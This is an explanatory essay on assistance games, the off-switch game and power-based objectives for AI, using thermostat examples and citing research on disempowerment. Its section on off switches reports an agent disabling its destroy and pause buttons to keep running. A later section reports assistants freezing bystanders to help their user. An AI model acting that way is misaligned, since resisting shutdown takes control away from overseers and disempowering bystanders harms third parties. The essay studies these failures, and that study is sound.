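In an assistance game, an agent tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is, so it learns from what the person does. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how this uncertainty can give an agent a reason to let the person override it. The robot in the paper can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide.

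Suppose that holding a thermostat at 78°F is worth 1 point to 90% of households, because it lowers their risk of a blackout, and −5 points to the other 10%, where someone is ill. The controller cannot distinguish the two groups. Locking every thermostat at 78°F is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 points per household on average. Setting them to 78°F but letting people override the change is worth 0.9, because only the households with someone ill undo it. If the other households override by mistake with probability m, the average is 0.9 × (1 − m), which is better than the lock unless m is above about 56%.

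If the controller is certain that the adjustment is good for a household, the lock is worth 1 and the override is worth 1 − m, so any chance that the household makes a mistake favors the lock. Sometimes a lock is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't show the child an off switch. But an overconfident controller would treat adults the same way.

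On the street, the recommendation depends on how sure the controller is and how often it expects people to err. The off-switch game also includes only one person, but during a shortage an override can be right for the household that uses it and bad for its neighbors. The controller therefore still needs a way to weigh households' wishes against each other.

Private information can weaken the case for waiting even when nobody makes mistakes. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an assistant knows which operating system version some code is compatible with, but only the user knows which version the computer runs. Even if the user is perfectly rational, the best joint strategy can have the assistant sometimes act without waiting. Similarly, a grid operator knows the state of the grid, while a household knows it has a newborn.

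Assistance games were once practical only in very small worlds. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help build houses in a version of the game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A simulated person working alone finished about 71% of a house with 200 building actions. With the assistant, the pair finished about 80%, and the person used 158 actions. The assistant also saved real players work. In one case it built walls too high, then removed the rest of the extra blocks after the player broke one. It treated the correction as information about what the player wanted, whereas a utility that only counts overrides doesn't use corrections this way.

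This method needs an accurate model of how people behave, but people's choices don't always reveal what they want. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone who has to choose between options they can't compare will look irrational, because they may choose differently the next time. A controller could mistake this inconsistency for error and give the person's override less weight.

People may also like answers that weaken their control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested preference models, which developers use to train assistants toward answers people like. The models sometimes scored a potentially disempowering answer higher than an alternative that wasn't. An agent that learns what pleases people in the moment could therefore learn to take decisions away from them.

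### Rewarding what people are able to do

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) describes an agent that tries to increase people's ability to reach any of a wide range of goals. The agent needs a model of how people would behave if they had each goal, but it doesn't need to guess which goals they currently have.

A goal is a set of states that a person might want the world to be in. The person's *goal-attainment capability*, C, is 1 if the world is already in one of those states. Otherwise it is

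C = γ × (average C over the possible next states)

and it is 0 if everything ends without the person reaching the goal. With γ = 0.99, a goal that someone has a 50% chance of reaching in exactly two steps, and otherwise never reaches, has a C of 0.5 × 0.99², or about 0.49.

*Individual power*, I, combines a person's capabilities across all possible goals:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

Heitzig and Potham suggest setting ζ = 2, which favors reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes then has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power, while someone with a 50% chance of reaching whichever of four goals they choose has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

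*Aggregate power*, P, combines everyone's individual power:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The parameter ξ sets how strongly P protects the people with the least power. Heitzig and Potham derive most of these formulas from axioms, which are conditions they want any measure of power to satisfy. The main ones are:

| Axiom | What it requires | Effect on the formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachable goals | Adding a goal the person can't reach changes nothing | Such goals add 0 to the sum |
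| Reliability | Shifting capability from a harder goal to an easier one raises power | ζ is above 1 |
| Delay | Discounting every capability equally doesn't change any ranking | C enters as a power, and I as an exponent |
| Additivity | One person's power over two unrelated matters is the sum of the two | The logarithms |
| Focus on disempowerment | Adding an all-powerful person doesn't change P | A person's term shrinks to 0 as their power grows |
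| Inequality aversion | Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises P | ξ is above 0 |
| Limited trade-off | Some losses are too large for any gain to one equally powerful person to offset | ξ is above 0 |

Either of the last two is enough if the others hold. The axioms do not fully determine the formula for C, and Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest version.

The agent's full objective, L, extends P over time and over uncertain futures, and adds parameters that penalize uneven or unpredictable power. The agent maximizes L "softly", meaning it usually but not always picks the highest-scoring action. This is a precaution against errors in the metric.

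### Two households with 16 settings

A household that can choose freely among 16 thermostat settings has log₂ 16 = 4 bits of power, if we ignore delays and everything else the household does. A household with a locked thermostat has one possible outcome, so it has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. With ξ = 1, P for two households is:

| Household A | Household B | P |
|---|---|---|
| 16 settings (4 bits) | 16 settings (4 bits) | 3 |
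| 4 settings (2 bits) | 4 settings (2 bits) | 1 |
| 16 settings (4 bits) | Locked (0 bits) | −0.09 |
| About a million settings (20 bits) | Locked (0 bits) | Just below 0 |
| Locked (0 bits) | Locked (0 bits) | −1 |

In the third row, P is −log₂(1/16 + 1), or about −0.09. The locked household contributes the 1. The free household's term can shrink toward zero but not below it, so no gain to that household can raise P above 0. Restricting both households to four settings each gives a better score than locking one and leaving the other free.

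The axioms allow any ξ above 0. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) chose ξ = 1 so that no gain to one other person could justify taking away someone's last either-or choice.

Gains to several people can still justify it. In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to k others, who start with one bit each, can't offset the loss of a person's last bit if

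k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

With ξ = 1, this guarantees protection only against gains to one other person. If two others rise from 1 bit to 3, the sum inside the logarithm falls from 1.5 to 1.25, and P improves despite the loss. Guaranteeing protection against gains to 1,000 others requires a ξ of about 10.

### The blackout in bits

To compare a lock with a blackout, we also need to count what else a home can do with electricity. Suppose each home has 16 thermostat settings and four other appliances that can be on or off, which gives another 16 combinations. By the additivity axiom, a free home has 4 + 4 = 8 bits. A lock leaves it with 4 bits and a blackout with 0. For the 100 homes, P is:

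| Operator's choice | P with ξ = 1 | P with ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (14 blackouts) | −3.84 | −3.81 |
| Adjust, with overrides (3 blackouts) | −1.76 | −1.59 |
| Lock all 100 | −2.64 | 1.36 |

With ξ = 1, the adjustment with overrides scores better on the metric than the lock, as long as no more than about two in five households override. With ξ = 2, the lock scores better, because the three homes without power are the worst off and their losses now dominate the score. Concern for the least powerful can therefore protect a locked household from its neighbors, but it can also justify locking 100 households to spare three from losing power.

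The calculation treats all thermostats alike. If heat could kill someone in a locked home, the long-term objective would count the loss of everything that person could have done later, but only if the agent's model included the risk.

### An agent that protects its own off switch

An agent that increases people's power also has a reason to keep itself running. Heitzig and Potham analyze an agent that can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. In most cases the agent keeps the pause button working, because pausing it is one of people's options. But it disables the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently take away its help. If it estimates that its help is valuable enough, or predicts that people will pause it too often, it may disable both.

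The rule that protects overrides forbids this. A designer could combine the two ideas by keeping overrides as a hard constraint and using the power metric to choose among the remaining actions. Heitzig and Potham suggest a different combination, in which the agent assists a particular person but may take only actions that aren't expected to reduce humanity's long-term power. They warn that such limits could leave the agent with no permitted action.

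### When helping one person disempowers another

Many assistants work for one user, and other people may get in the way. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to these bystanders in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. The tests take place on 5 × 5 grids with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each try to reach a goal square, and a new goal appears whenever they succeed.

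The researchers measured the bystander's *empowerment*, which is how much its choice of action affects where it is three steps later. They counted a layout as disempowering if the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of capability. They trained some assistants to maximize the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it.

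| What the assistant can do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure arose because the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal, and froze the bystander to remove it. In Ashby's terms, the assistant reduced the variety of the disturbances. The assistant that maximized the user's empowerment already modeled the bystander as moving at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

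The lower figures are harder to interpret. The paper's definition counts any loss, however small, so an assistant that affected bystanders purely by chance could produce losses in about half the layouts. Some losses also came from failing to help. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner and the trained assistant left it there, while a random one might have moved the box by accident.

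Counting everyone's power answers part of this objection. Suppose an assistant can raise its user's power from 4 bits to 9 by freezing a bystander, whose power drops from 4 bits to 0. The plain sum of their power also rises, from 8 bits to 9. But with ξ = 1, P falls from 3 to just below 0, so an agent that maximized P would have a strong reason not to freeze the bystander.

Yang and colleagues tested only the plain sum. They examined 106 layouts where an assistant devoted to the user had disempowered the bystander. An assistant that maximized the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals with this assistant. Someone who pays for a personal assistant may not want to give up goals for a bystander's sake, and companies have little reason to sell an assistant that makes this trade.

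An agent's objective can also include only the people the agent knows about. To compute the sum, the agent must know what actions each bystander can take, and Yang and colleagues doubt that this is realistic with many bystanders. In a large population, P lets many people's gains outweigh one person's loss unless ξ is very high. A bystander therefore still needs an override or a right to complain, even if the agent's objective counts everyone.

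### Which options count

Someone has to list the possible goals, and the list can change the result. If a thermostat's software counts half degrees instead of whole ones, 16 settings become 32, and the household's score rises by one bit even though the household is no freer. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the score can be distorted if some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest making every state in the agent's model a possible goal, but then the score depends on how finely the model divides the world.

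Trivial choices make this problem worse. Suppose a utility locks a thermostat but lets the household choose among 16 colors for its display. If the colors count as goals, the locked household has 4 bits, as many as a household that can choose its temperature. Locking both households' thermostats this way would leave P at 3. An institution that wanted a good score could take away the choices people care about and replace them with ones that make no difference to it.

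One remedy is to weight each goal by how likely people are to have it. Heitzig and Potham propose this as a middle ground between their approach and assistance games, in which the agent gradually learns people's goals. The display colors would then get almost no weight, but the agent would again have to judge what people want. An unusual goal might count for very little, even if it matters a great deal to the person who has it.

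Too many options can overwhelm people, and the metric accounts for this. If people choose less accurately from a long menu, their capability to reach each goal falls, so the agent will offer a shorter menu.

Harmful options are more difficult. Heitzig and Potham expect their agent to give people the means to harm themselves only if it predicts that they most probably won't, and to be even more reluctant if the means could harm others. This is sensible with a dangerous tool, but it makes a person's freedom depend on a prediction of what they will do. As with Chicago's list, such a prediction can restrict someone who has done nothing wrong.

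### The cost of computing power

Calculating the metric exactly requires working backward through every possible future. Even 100 thermostats with 16 settings each have 16¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of settings, or about 10¹²⁰. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham instead let an agent learn by trial and error in a small grid, where a locked door separated a person from a goal the agent didn't know. In all five runs, the agent learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The experiment included only one person, so it didn't test how P balances one person's power against another's.

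Approximations can work at larger scales if they measure something simpler. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that learns to write only the text another language model finds predictable, so the programmer can concentrate on design decisions. The method doesn't need a list of goals or have to infer what the programmer wants. But predictability is an imperfect guide to which decisions matter, because a programmer may care about a choice that most people would make the same way.
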